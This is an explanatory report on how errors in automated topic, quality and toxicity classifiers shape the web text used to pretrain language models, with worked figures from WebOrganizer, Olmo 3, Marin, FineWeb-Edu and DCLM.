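# How errors in automated topic, quality and toxicity classifiers shape pretraining data

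## How classifiers decide what a language model is trained on

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. This text, called the pretraining corpus, comes mostly from the web. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages.

Developers discard most of that archive before training. It is too large for people to read, so they filter it with software, using fixed rules for the crude cases and classifiers for the rest. A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that gives each page a label ("health", "sports") or a score (how educational or abusive the page is). At a given error rate, the number of mistakes grows with the archive. Essential AI, a company in San Francisco, labelled 23.6 billion pages for its corpus *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025); a classifier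 that mislabels one page in a hundred would mislabel 236 million of them. If those pages share a subject, dialect or country, the training data may contain noticeably less or more material of that kind than it would without the errors.

### From crawled page to training text

Extraction pulls the main text out of a web page's HTML, the code in which an article sits among menus, adverts and cookie notices. Common Crawl supplies a ready-made text version, but most large pipelines parse the HTML themselves for more control. *FLUX* (2026), which describes one such pipeline, treats the choice of parser as a trade-off between how much text is kept, how clean it is and how much computing it takes. Extraction can lose text before any classifier has scored it. Reflection, which makes the downloadable model Beam, wrote its own parser because open-source ones often corrupt or drop formulas and code,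 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Language identification comes next. FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, first drops pages whose addresses appear on a list of adult sites, then runs a fast classifier called fastText over the extracted text and keeps a page if its score for English reaches 0.65. About 40% of documents pass. *FineWeb2* (2025) builds a multilingual corpus from the other 60%.

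Hand-written rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. These rules favor some kinds of text over others. Reflection ran a standard set of them, at the usual settings, on the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen for Beam, and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the text in each collection. Deduplication removes exact and near copies. According to the comparison in *CORTEX* (2026), four well-known open corpora (FineWeb, DCLM, C4 and Nemotron-CC) all include this step, though pipelines differ on where they put it.

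The classifiers then score the remaining pages, and the developer sets a threshold score that separates the pages the filter keeps from those it removes. Reflection's figures give a sense of the proportions. They are in trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and exclude pages in other languages. The last column is calculated by division.

| Web text for Beam | At the start | After removing near copies | After rules | After quality classifiers | Share left |
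|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 (none applied) | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Science and engineering | 6.91 | 3.99 | 3.38 | 2.29 | 33% |
| Other English | 100.8 | 47.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 7% |

Small topic classifiers had already sorted the pages into these rows, and each row had its own rules. So a chemistry page that the topic classifier missed was grouped with the general English text, where it was much less likely to be kept.

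Besides removing text, developers can change its sampling rate, showing the model some text more often than it occurs in the corpus (upsampling) and other text less often. Reflection ranked its general English text into twenty tiers by quality score, dropped the bottom eleven and repeated the rest about one and a half times on average, with the best text repeated at most about twice. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model, had 34 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and put 152 billion into the final mix by repeating each page about four and a half times. With this approach, a page whose quality score is too low may stay in the corpus but appear less often in training.

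### Topic, quality and toxicity

A topic classifier assigns a page to a subject. A toxicity classifier scores text for insult, hate, sexual content and similar harm, and a high score usually removes the page. (Developers have other ways of filtering for harm; *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 technical reports, sorts them into eight strategies.)

Quality classifiers are harder to define because people use the word "quality" constantly but seldom define it, as *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) points out. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with ten published classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. It defines quality as predicted usefulness for pretraining, which is itself a stand-in for benchmark scores.

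One common recipe works as follows, in the account of Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. The developer picks a reference set of text considered good, for instance answers from a forum where people explain things simply. An equal number of ordinary web pages goes beside it. Software turns every document into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learns to tell the two piles apart. Its score for a page *x* is the estimated probability that *x* came from the good pile, and the developer keeps the top-scoring fraction of the web. For an ideal classifier the score is

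s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref and p_web are the probabilities of finding such a page in the reference set and on the web at large. The score depends only on the ratio of the two. A page therefore does well partly by resembling the reference text and partly by being unlike the ordinary web, and of two pages equally typical of the reference set, the one written more like everything else online ranks lower.

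Another method is distillation, in which a large language model (the teacher) grades a sample of pages and a smaller model (the student) learns to imitate its grades. This reduces the computation needed to label the full dataset. Essential AI's teacher, with 32 billion parameters, labelled 1.4 pages a second on one processor, while its student, with half a billion, labelled about 70. The student's smaller size alone made it 3.6 times faster. Most of the gain came from training it to write shorter labels, using 51 tokens per page instead of the teacher's 791, and a little more came from dropping the instructions. The whole job took about 90,000 processor-hours and would have taken the teacher more than four million. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) distilled its topic classifier from a still larger model for the same reason.

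### Where the errors come from

A filter can wrongly remove pages or wrongly keep them. Precision and recall measure how well a classifier applies a given label. Precision is the share of pages receiving the label that deserve it, and recall is the share of pages deserving the label that receive it. Mistakes can arise in four places, and neither measure shows which one is responsible.

The categories may fit the web badly. A page about the price of insulin concerns both health and politics, and a scheme that allows one label per page will leave one of them out. Essential AI measured how closely its teacher agreed with two other large models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.88 for broad subjects such as science, 0.81 for subjects like mathematics, 0.64 for subjects like algebra, and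 0.52 for a page's "technical correctness". Two other candidate teachers also scored lower on the same categories, which suggests that the categories caused the disagreement more than any one model did.

The labels a classifier learns from may be wrong even when the category is clear. The choice of teacher mattered for judging whether a page contained debris from extraction, where one candidate reached a kappa of 0.81 with the reference models and another reached 0.57. Essential AI rejected the candidate with the best overall agreement (0.80, against 0.74 for the one it chose) because it was too slow. The reference annotators were also language models, so an error they all share would not show up in these figures. Reflection checked the model it used to judge quality against human choices on a small set of pages picked for being unambiguous, and reached 0.82 after some tuning. People who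 label pages by hand also make mistakes, and a classifier trained on their labels will reproduce the consistent ones.

A student classifier may imitate its teacher imperfectly. Essential AI's student came close on average, with a kappa of 0.71 against the teacher's 0.74. It lost nothing on broad subjects and beat the teacher on technical correctness, 0.72 to 0.52. But it fell from 0.74 to 0.27 on extraction debris, and from 0.66 to 0.48 on whether part of a page was missing. Anyone who checked only the average would trust some labels that are close to useless.

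Finally, the threshold may be set at the wrong level. Essential AI trained a simple classifier to find mathematics and tested its recall on about 16,000 pages from websites that people had checked. With a threshold of 0.5, it found 74.6% of these pages and kept 3.8% of the whole collection. With the same scores and a threshold of 0.1, it found 98.5% and kept 47.9%. Mathematics makes up less than half a percent of Common Crawl, so nearly everything kept at the lower threshold was not mathematics. No threshold would have let this classifier match the large teacher model, whose own label for mathematics found 98.0% of the pages while keeping 0.5% of the collection.

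### Rare pages and small groups

Two invented examples show how respectable error rates can produce lopsided results.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of 10 million pages, or 10,000 pages, is hazardous, for example because it explains how to make a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly removes 1% of the rest classifies about 99% of all pages correctly. It removes 9,000 hazardous pages and leaves 1,000, but it also removes 99,900 harmless ones because harmless pages are far more common. Its precision, the share of removed pages that are hazardous, is 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8%.

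The 1% of harmless pages that a filter for dangerous biology wrongly removes will mostly be about biology. Losing a random 1% would hardly matter, but if all 99,900 pages came out of 300,000 pages of ordinary medicine and microbiology, a third of that material would be gone. A stricter threshold catches more hazardous pages but also removes more harmless ones. If the developer set it so that the filter caught 99% of hazardous pages and wrongly removed 10% of the others, only 100 hazardous pages would remain, but 999,000 harmless ones would be lost.

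For the other example, suppose that some group of people writes 2% of the pages in a corpus, and that a strict quality filter keeps 3% of the group's pages and 10% of everyone else's. Out of a million pages the group wrote 20,000, of which 600 survive. The others wrote 980,000, of which 98,000 survive. The group's share falls from 2% to 600 out of 98,600, about 0.6%. In general, if a group's share is p and the filter keeps a fraction a of its pages and b of the rest, the new share is

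pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

which for a small group is close to p times a/b.

A small difference in classifier scores can greatly reduce a group's share of the training data. If scores follow a bell curve and the group's average is 0.6 standard deviations below everyone else's, a threshold that keeps 10% of the other pages keeps 3% of the group's. A lenient threshold that keeps 90% of the other pages would keep 75% of the group's, reducing a 2% share to 1.7%. The classifier and the gap in scores are the same in both cases, so most of the loss in the group's share comes from the strictness of the threshold.

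### Three separate questions

People tend to conflate whether a classifier makes errors, whether those errors change the corpus, and whether the changes to the corpus affect the model. A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the next.

A classifier's errors do not always change the make-up of a corpus. Essential AI's labels for extraction debris have no effect until somebody filters on them, and errors spread evenly across all subjects and authors shrink a corpus but leave its proportions the same. The make-up can also change when the classifier makes no errors. In the example of the small group, the fall from 2% to 0.6% does not show that the filter misjudged any pages. The group's pages may really have been worse by the developer's standard (many of them might be spam), or the classifier may have mistaken an unfamiliar style for poor writing. Somebody has to read a sample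 of the removed pages to find out which.

Even when filtering changes the corpus, the model may turn out much the same. *DETER* (2026), which tests ways to keep a model from learning medicine, cites evidence from Shilov and colleagues (2025) that the model's prediction errors on the unwanted subject fall quickly when even a few documents get past the filter. The 1,000 hazardous pages left in the first example might therefore defeat much of the filter's purpose. The same work cites a finding by Rathi and Radford (2026) that even weak classifiers filter effectively if the developer accepts low precision to get high recall and uses enough computing power for pretraining. The resulting model, however, performs somewhat worse at everything.

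The measured effect of filtering also depends on the test. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models on more and more strictly filtered text. The models' scores on a set of school science questions generally rose as the filter became stricter. For most reference sets, their ability to predict the reference text, which the filter had used to define "good", first improved and then declined. For two of the sets, the strictest filter left the model worse at this than no filter did. Someone who looked only at the science scores would wrongly conclude that the filter had brought the model closer to the reference text.

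Reflection's engineers also note that their classifiers' agreement with human judgement does not necessarily predict a benefit in training, so they tested both. On their small hand-picked set, which included well-written pages on taboo subjects, the published quality classifiers from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu separated good pages from bad with scores of 0.65 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their own scored 0.91. In this case the more accurate classifier also selected better training data, and training on its selection was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as training on DCLM's. This is a yes to the third question, but a narrow one, because the test measures how much computing the model needs to learn to predict general web text, not whether it ended up knowing less about some subject or part of the world.

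### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely answer any of the three questions for a commercial model, because they would need the scores, the threshold and a sample of the removed text. The Beam report gives more detail on quality than most, including the tokens lost at each stage, the classifiers' test scores, the fraction of general English text kept and the repetition rates. But it breaks the losses down only into the four rows of the table above, even though Reflection had its own topic classifiers and used them to pick training examples. The quality classifier removed 55% of the general English text that had survived the rules, but readers cannot tell whether the removed text leaned towards religion, local news or websites from Nigeria.

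The paper has one paragraph on harmful content, which states that automated filtering removed sexual and other unsuitable material and scrubbed sensitive personal data. The paragraph doesn't name any classifier or give any thresholds or quantities. An appendix lists a count of blocked words and a category of blocked web address among the signals computed for every page, but doesn't say which pages, if any, were removed because of either signal. The paper describes filters tailored to individual harms as a plan for future models.

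Other developers typically publish less. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 models or groups of models, all with public weights, against a published list of transparency criteria. For 27 of these, the developers release the weights but not the data or the training code. The documentation gave the purpose of each processing step for 14 of the 27, a full list of the methods for 10, and an account of how the developers carried them out for 6. None of the 27 had an adequate breakdown of the corpus by domain. The standard was strict enough to exclude Meta's split for Llama 3.1 into general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, code, and multilingual text, which was considered too broad. (Reflection's summary table for Beam, which appeared after the audit closed, gives a similar split.) All 14 fully open models met the processing criteria, but only three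 met the domain criterion.

A published threshold is useful only to someone who can see the pages on either side of it. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open multilingual models, states that the developers excluded any web document with a quality score below 0.8. They released the filtering software but did not keep the raw data, so anyone who wants to know what fell below 0.8 has to collect the pages and run the filter again.

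## Labelling web pages by topic: WebOrganizer and Olmo 3

Early pretraining corpora combined named sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and books, so their developers knew roughly what was in them. A corpus taken from Common Crawl has no such divisions. Sorting it by website doesn't help much because there are so many sites. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted 18,500 sites with more than a thousand pages each and 14.7 million smaller ones. In February 2025 they released WebOrganizer, which gives every page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial, product page or comment section. A paper on machine learning would be Science & Technology by topic and Academic Writing by format.

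The WebOrganizer researchers wrote the categories themselves, borrowing from existing web directories, and tested them by having Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, label sample pages. Where the model's choice between two categories was uncertain, they merged the two or added a rule. They put rare subjects into larger categories, so mathematics is part of Science & Technology, and farming, mining and manufacturing share the Industrial topic.

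### Pages on the border

The model assigns each page its single most prominent topic, using short notes on how to handle ambiguous cases. Health includes medicine, mental health and veterinary science, but health insurance belongs to Finance & Business. A page explaining how to appeal when an insurer refuses to pay for chemotherapy would therefore probably be labelled Finance & Business. Travel covers hotels and cruises, but detailed descriptions of tourist destinations belong to History, which includes geography. Two pages about the same temple can therefore get different labels if one focuses on the building and the other on where to stay.

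Sex education pages are harder to label. One rule assigns educational pages to the subject they teach, which keeps a page about contraception out of Education & Jobs but leaves open which other topic it belongs to. Health seems the natural choice, but the model might label a frank page for teenagers as Adult, the only one of the 24 topics with no note on what it covers.

A classifier that puts the chemotherapy page under finance is correctly following the rules. Even so, someone who later searches for "health" text may miss the page, and someone who trains on less "finance" may drop it. Wettig and colleagues say that there are many valid ways to divide up the web and that theirs is not a "ground truth". They suggest that later versions could allow several labels per page.

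WebOrganizer's downloadable topic classifier could already support something close to that, because it returns a probability for every topic. For example, it might give the page on the price of insulin a 50% probability of being about health and 45% of being about politics. Wettig and colleagues kept only the most likely topic in their own experiments.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Wettig and colleagues distilled the topic labels of Llama-3.1-405B into a classifier with 140 million parameters. They trained it first on a million pages labelled by a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, then on 80,000 pages labelled by the 405B model. In both stages, the Llama model's prompt contained the page's address and text, the 24 topic descriptions and five worked examples of difficult cases. The Llama model answered with a letter from A to X, and the classifier learned to reproduce the probabilities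 of all 24 letters rather than just the top choice. They trained a separate classifier for formats in the same way.

The table gives the results, in percent, for the classifiers as released and for two variants.

| Classifier | Topics, average | Topics, worst | Formats, average | Formats, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 93.5 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 80.5 |
| Without the two-stage training | 91.8 | 84.3 | 90.2 | 74.1 |
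| Without the web address | 92.1 | 86.0 | 88.9 | 80.2 |

These figures are easy to misread as the share of pages with the right topic. They measure how often the small classifier agrees with the large Llama model, and if both file sex education under Adult, that counts as a success. Wettig and colleagues read sample labels while designing the categories, but they report no score against human judgement. (On a public website, Wettig and colleagues let anyone click on a topic and read randomly chosen pages from it, with a warning that the labels may be wrong.)

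The figures also cover only the 86% of validation pages for which the large model gave its chosen topic a probability of at least 75%. Agreement across the whole validation set could be anywhere from about 80%, if the small classifier disagreed with the large one on every remaining page, to about 94%, if it agreed on every one. The excluded 14% presumably include many pages on the border between two topics, where the rules matter most.

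When Wettig and colleagues shuffled the order of the categories and examples in the prompt, even the large model changed about 2% of its topic labels and 3% of its format labels on pages where it had been confident.

The paper describes the "worst" column as the worst accuracy "when predicting a certain label", which could mean either recall or precision. If it means precision, at most about 13% of the pages assigned to any topic are misfiled, at least among the confident cases. If it means recall, the table gives no such limit for any topic.

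### From labels to a training mixture

Once every page has a topic, a developer can choose how much of each topic to train on. Wettig and colleagues chose the proportions experimentally, using an adapted version of a method called RegMix. They created 512 random mixtures of the 24 topics and trained a tiny 50-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of each. They measured how well each model predicted the correct answers to two benchmarks. MMLU consists of exam questions in many academic subjects, and HellaSwag questions involve choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene.

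A regression model made of decision trees learned to predict the benchmark result from the 24 proportions. On 50 held-out mixtures, it got the ranking nearly right, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A search program then used the model to score millions of hypothetical mixtures and picked the one with the best predicted result. The search capped each topic at 6.5 times its natural share. The corpus had 200 billion tokens and a full training run needed about 30 billion, so under this cap no page had to appear twice.

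The table shows some of the results, as percentages of the text.

| Topic | Corpus | Mixture for MMLU | Mixture for HellaSwag | Mixture for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 26.3 | 2.3 | 25.5 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.0 | 5.1 | 7.1 |
| Finance & Business | 7.5 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 4.5 |
| Home & Hobbies | 5.9 | 1.1 | 16.5 | 10.9 |
| Social Life | 4.8 | 0.1 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
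| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

When pages are selected by topic, a page's label has a large effect on whether it is used for training. With random selection, each page would have about a 15% chance of being among the 30 billion tokens. Under the mixture for both benchmarks, the chance is about 93% for a page labelled as science and 7% for one labelled as finance, so a physics page mislabelled as finance will most likely be left out. The page about insurance and chemotherapy also has a 7% chance, but would have had a 16% chance with a health label. Under the mixture for MMLU alone, a sex education page has about a 32% chance if it is labelled as health and practically none if it is labelled as adult.

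To test the mixtures, Wettig and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters and averaged their accuracy over nine benchmarks. Text in its natural proportions gave 51.6%. Reweighting the topics raised this to 53.7%, reweighting the formats to 53.4%, and doing both to 54.6%. Reweighting also helped when combined with two quality filters, which themselves shift the proportions of topics. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.2% with FineWeb-Edu's filter and from 55.1% to 56.1% with DCLM's.

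Topic proportions affect the model, although the gains are uneven. The topic mixture raised the score on an easy science test from 62.2% to 70.3%. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, one of the two benchmarks it was meant to improve, from 57.5% to 56.2%. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predicted mixtures are sensitive to noise and may not carry over to larger models. Their experiment also can't show how labelling errors affect the models, because every model in it used labels from the same classifier.

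### How errors get upsampled

As with the filter for hazardous pages, a low error rate can still badly contaminate a rare topic. In another invented example, a corpus has a million pages, and 10,000 of them (1%) are about some subject. Adult, the smallest WebOrganizer topic, has about this share. A classifier with 87% recall finds 8,700 of the 10,000. If it also mislabels 0.5% of all other pages as this topic, it adds 4,950 more. Of the 13,650 pages that now carry the label, 36% are about something else.

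The classifier correctly identifies whether a page belongs to this subject for 99.4% of the million pages. But if the developer upsamples the bucket by 6.5 times, the 4,950 pages misfiled in it also appear 6.5 times as often in the training data. The 1,300 pages on the subject that the classifier missed stay in other buckets and are weighted with them. If the developer drops the bucket instead, the 4,950 misfiled pages are removed too, and the 1,300 missed pages remain.

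With the same error rates and a topic that makes up 8% of the corpus, only about 6% of the bucket would be wrong.

A rate of 0.5% is nearly twice what WebOrganizer's 6.5% of disagreements would produce if they were spread evenly over 24 topics. Each bucket would then receive misfiled pages equal to about 0.27% of the corpus, and about 24% of the small bucket would be wrong. Real confusions are not spread evenly, so some topics would do better and some worse. Precision figures for each topic would show whether 0.5% is realistic. Wettig and colleagues don't report them, but the paper on a later model does, for a weaker classifier that uses the same 24 topics.

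### Olmo 3's cheaper classifier

*Olmo 3*, from December 2025, comes from the Allen Institute for AI, where several of WebOrganizer's designers also work. Its web pool held 9.7 billion pages after deduplication, and labelling them all with even a 140-million-parameter classifier would have taken too much compute. The team therefore used a FastText classifier, which relies on the words and short phrases in a page but captures little of how they fit together. They trained it on the pages that Llama had labelled for WebOrganizer and another 506,746 labelled by two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

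The team tested it on 20,000 pages that Wettig and colleagues had set aside. Overall precision and recall were both 0.762, which is also the accuracy, because each page had one true label and one predicted label. This figure can't be compared directly with WebOrganizer's 93.5%, because the test included the pages on which the large model had been unsure. But it is below the range of 80 to 94% calculated above for WebOrganizer on all pages, which suggests that the classifier that takes less compute is less accurate.

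The table shows ten of the 24 topics. The last column is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of pages in the bucket for every page that belongs to the topic.

| Topic | Precision | Recall | Bucket size relative to topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and Dining | 0.860 | 0.896 | 1.04 |
| Sports and Fitness | 0.850 | 0.890 | 1.05 |
| Health | 0.824 | 0.820 | 1.00 |
| Politics | 0.786 | 0.790 | 1.01 |
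| Science, Math and Technology | 0.665 | 0.693 | 1.04 |
| Social Life | 0.609 | 0.649 | 1.07 |
| Software Development | 0.613 | 0.781 | 1.27 |
| Education and Jobs | 0.789 | 0.638 | 0.81 |
| History and Geography | 0.698 | 0.574 | 0.82 |
| Adult Content | 0.894 | 0.575 | 0.64 |

Some real buckets have error rates close to the invented bucket's 36%. About 39% of the pages in Software Development belong elsewhere, as do 39% in Social Life and 34% in Science, Math and Technology. The science bucket is still almost exactly the right size, because about as many pages are wrongly put into it as are wrongly left out. A chart of the corpus by topic would therefore look correct for science, even though a third of the pages counted as science were about something else.

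The pattern is different for adult content, where the classifier rarely applies the label wrongly but misses 42.5% of the pages that deserve it. A developer who gave the adult bucket no weight, as the mixture for MMLU did, would still have those pages in the corpus, labelled as other topics. About one page in ten in the adult bucket also belongs to another topic. The table doesn't show which topics get confused with which, so these pages could be about sex education, breast cancer or something unremarkable like lingerie reviews.

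That gap matters for judging the harm. A separate topic, Software, covers pages about using programs and also scores poorly (0.696 for precision and 0.639 for recall). If most of the pages wrongly labelled Software Development belong there, the model trains on somewhat more text about using programs than its developers intended, which is a minor problem. Training on mislabelled cookery pages would be a harder use of computing power to justify.

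Errors like these can be partly corrected when measuring a corpus. *The structure of broad topics on the Web* (2002) argued that a classifier need not be very accurate as long as it is much better than chance, because researchers can use a held-out sample to estimate which topics it confuses and correct for the errors. Olmo 3's figures allow a simple version of this. If Software Development made up 5% of labelled pages, dividing by 1.27 would give a corrected estimate of 3.9%, assuming the corpus resembles the test sample. But this corrects only the total and doesn't identify the mislabelled pages, so it doesn't help a developer decide which pages to train on.

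Olmo 3's developers made that decision with a procedure much like WebOrganizer's, using 30-million-parameter models and a larger set of benchmarks. The resulting mixture greatly increased the share of science and software development, two labels with low precision. The team then tested the mixture by training billion-parameter models. Compared with natural proportions, it improved results on 41 of 54 tasks and slightly worsened them on the other 13.

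### Quality ranking within a topic

Olmo 3 adds a step that gives topic labels a second job. Within each topic, the developers ranked pages by a quality score and cut the ranking into 20 tiers, for 480 groups in all. They discarded the bottom 40% of each topic and repeated the better pages more often, up to seven times for the top tier. How often a page appears depends on its rank *x* within its topic, from 0 for the worst page to 1 for the best:

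f(x) = 0 for x < 0.4, and f(x) = C(x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4.

For each topic, a program searches for values of C, p and λ that make the curve rise steadily, keep the top tier at or below seven copies, and make the area under the curve equal Z/X. Here X is the number of tokens the topic has, and Z is the number the mixture needs from it.

Because the ranking is relative, a mislabelled page is compared with the wrong pages. Suppose the quality classifier tends to score science pages higher than pages about social life. A mediocre physics page might rank at 0.35 among science pages and be discarded, but at 0.8 among social life pages and be kept, perhaps appearing several times. A page about friendship mislabelled as science would need a higher quality score than it should. The topic's overall weight then multiplies the effect. No one has published figures on how many pages this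 affects, but with about a quarter of labels in doubt, the number can't be small.

The procedure works well on average. In tests by Olmo 3's developers, combining reweighting by topic with repetition by quality gave better results on question answering, mathematics and code than either method alone.

### Marin's unnamed topics

Another way to deal with mislabelled topics is to avoid named topics. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes Datakit, a system that Marin used to do this in 2026. Marin is an open project that trains language models and publishes its work as it goes. Datakit started with 152 open datasets containing 18.7 billion documents. It used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, to sort the documents into 40 topics that no person had defined in advance. A separate quality classifier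 placed each document in one of five bands, with different thresholds for code, prose and mathematics. This produced 200 buckets, and Marin ran more than 1,000 small training experiments to fit a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the buckets' weights.

Marin used Datakit for its latest large run, apparently the 535-billion-parameter model announced in September (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). That model finished pretraining on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*). The team updated the data mixture during the run and later moved to a second phase of it, so the finished model is poor evidence for any one set of topic weights.

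Precision and recall do not apply to unsupervised topics, because there are no definitions to check the labels against, and nobody has to decide whether health insurance counts as finance. But a cluster can still combine pages that a developer would want to treat differently, and since it has no name, the developer may not notice. A small subject without its own cluster gets the weight of the larger subject around it. To find out whether the mixture reduced the amount of text about contraception, someone has to identify which of the 40 clusters contains it.

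Wettig and colleagues had also sorted their corpus into 24 clusters by the same kind of method. The clusters matched topics fairly closely but hardly matched formats. Reweighting the clusters raised the average benchmark score from 51.6% to 53.2%, close to the 53.7% they got with their carefully defined topics.

### Does fitting to benchmarks correct the errors?

This result gives some support to the optimistic view that the weighting procedure would work about as well without accurate labels, which are a convenience for people who read the documentation. The regression doesn't use the names of the topics. It estimates how a benchmark score changes when the model gets more of a given bucket, including any mislabelled pages. If a third of the "science" bucket is not science, the small models trained on that same third, so the bucket's weight already reflects it. A contaminated bucket that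 does little for the benchmark will get a low weight whatever its name.

The weights can look odd if you read the topic names literally. The mixture for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, raised the adult topic to 2.5 times its natural share. Useful pages may have been mislabelled as adult, descriptions of people and bodies in motion may help with everyday scenes, or the figure may be noise.

But the regression only sets weights for whole buckets. It can't raise the share of physics pages in a bucket while lowering the share of finance pages in the same bucket, so labelling errors still make the mixture worse whenever a cleaner division would have allowed a better one. The size of this effect is unknown. Wettig and colleagues compared different kinds of division, but not more and less accurate versions of the same one, and Olmo 3's mixture tests changed the weights and the repetition but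 kept the labels fixed.

The correction also depends on each bucket keeping the same mix of pages. Olmo 3's developers fitted their topic weights on an existing corpus, DCLM-Baseline, because their own was not ready, and expected the preferences to carry over. DCLM-Baseline had already been quality-filtered, so its buckets may well have held a different mix. In the invented example, the subject makes up 1% of the corpus and 64% of the bucket is on topic. If the subject made up 3%, with the same classifier and error rates, 84% of the bucket would be on topic. A weight chosen for the 84% bucket would bring in more than twice the intended share of misfiled pages if it were applied to the 64% bucket.

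The main reason for doubt is that the regression responds only to what the benchmarks test. The mixture for MMLU cut sports from 7.3% of the text to 0.1% and social life from 4.8% to 0.1%. These cuts also applied to any history or medicine pages misfiled under those topics. The loss of those pages might affect the regression only if an exam question depended on them. Otherwise the score did not fall, and the procedure recorded an improvement. A developer could check for this by adding a test on the subjects that the mixture cuts most, or by deliberately mislabelling another tenth of the pages and seeing whether any score changes.

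## Educational-quality filters that also select by topic: FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

Quality filters also change how much of each topic a corpus contains, even though they use no topic labels. Pages about some subjects tend to score higher than others, so a single threshold for the whole web removes a larger share of the pages on lower-scoring subjects. Researchers have studied this effect closely in two filters from 2024. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts the grades a large model would give pages for educational value. The filter from DCLM (DataComp for Language Models, a testbed for comparing training data) selects text that resembles a reference set.

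### How FineWeb-Edu grades a page

FineWeb's developers had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They prompted it to add points one at a time. A page gets one point if it has some basic information relevant to education, even if it is full of advertisements. It gets two if it covers educational material superficially or in a disorganized way, and three if it is coherent and introduces concepts from school curricula. Scores of four and five are for text like a good textbook chapter. The developers specified teaching "from primary school to grade school levels" so that Llama wouldn't favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

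On this scale, a page can lose points for its subject as well as its writing. A clear, accurate report of a football match should get only one or two points because it introduces nothing from a school curriculum. Good lecture notes on quantum mechanics should get only three, because the criteria for the fourth point exclude concepts too advanced for schoolchildren.

The developers then trained a small model on 410,000 of the grades, rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more. This cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. On pages held back from training, the small model had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.82 for separating pages graded 3 or more from the rest. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes a similar classifier for Arabic, reports that the small model was much worse at predicting the exact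 grade, with an average F1 of 0.50. Both scores were calculated as if Llama's grades were correct.

For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) asked master's students to grade 100 pages by the same criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, a later version of the same model. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the researchers chose pages whose scores had changed a lot in another experiment.

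In that experiment, a large model rewrote 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation and keep the information. The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7% of the pages moved from below the threshold to above it, which is a lot for a filter that keeps less than a tenth of the text. Some of the increase may be fair, since the prompt penalizes disorganized pages and a rewrite can fix that. But two pages with the same educational content can still fall on opposite sides of the threshold because of how they are written.

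### How DCLM scores resemblance

DCLM's filter is a FastText classifier, the same simple kind of model that Olmo 3's developers used for topics. It scores a page by its words and two-word phrases. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's positive training examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from highly rated answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The negative examples are random web pages. Wettig and colleagues point out that most of the positive text is conversations with GPT-4.

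*Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) analyzes pages that received unexpected scores from a classifier built in the same way. It suggests that the classifier learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. It also suggests that the classifier may have overfitted to the symbols used in code and mathematics, which are more common in OpenHermes than on the web.

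### Topics and formats that gain or lose

Wettig and colleagues scored their corpus of 200 billion tokens with both classifiers, kept the top 30 billion tokens in each case, and counted the topics and formats that remained. In the table, 2.0 means the filter doubled a category's share of the text, and 0.5 means it halved that share.

| Topic | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | Format | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
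| History | 4.0 | 1.4 | Knowledge Article | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| Science & Technology | 3.8 | 2.0 | Academic Writing | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Health | 2.2 | 1.2 | Nonfiction Writing | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Education & Jobs | 1.6 | 0.6 | Tutorial | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Software Development | 1.6 | 2.2 | Q&A Forum | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| Politics | 1.1 | 1.6 | Audio Transcript | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Home & Hobbies | 0.5 | 0.4 | Creative Writing | 0.7 | 2.9 |
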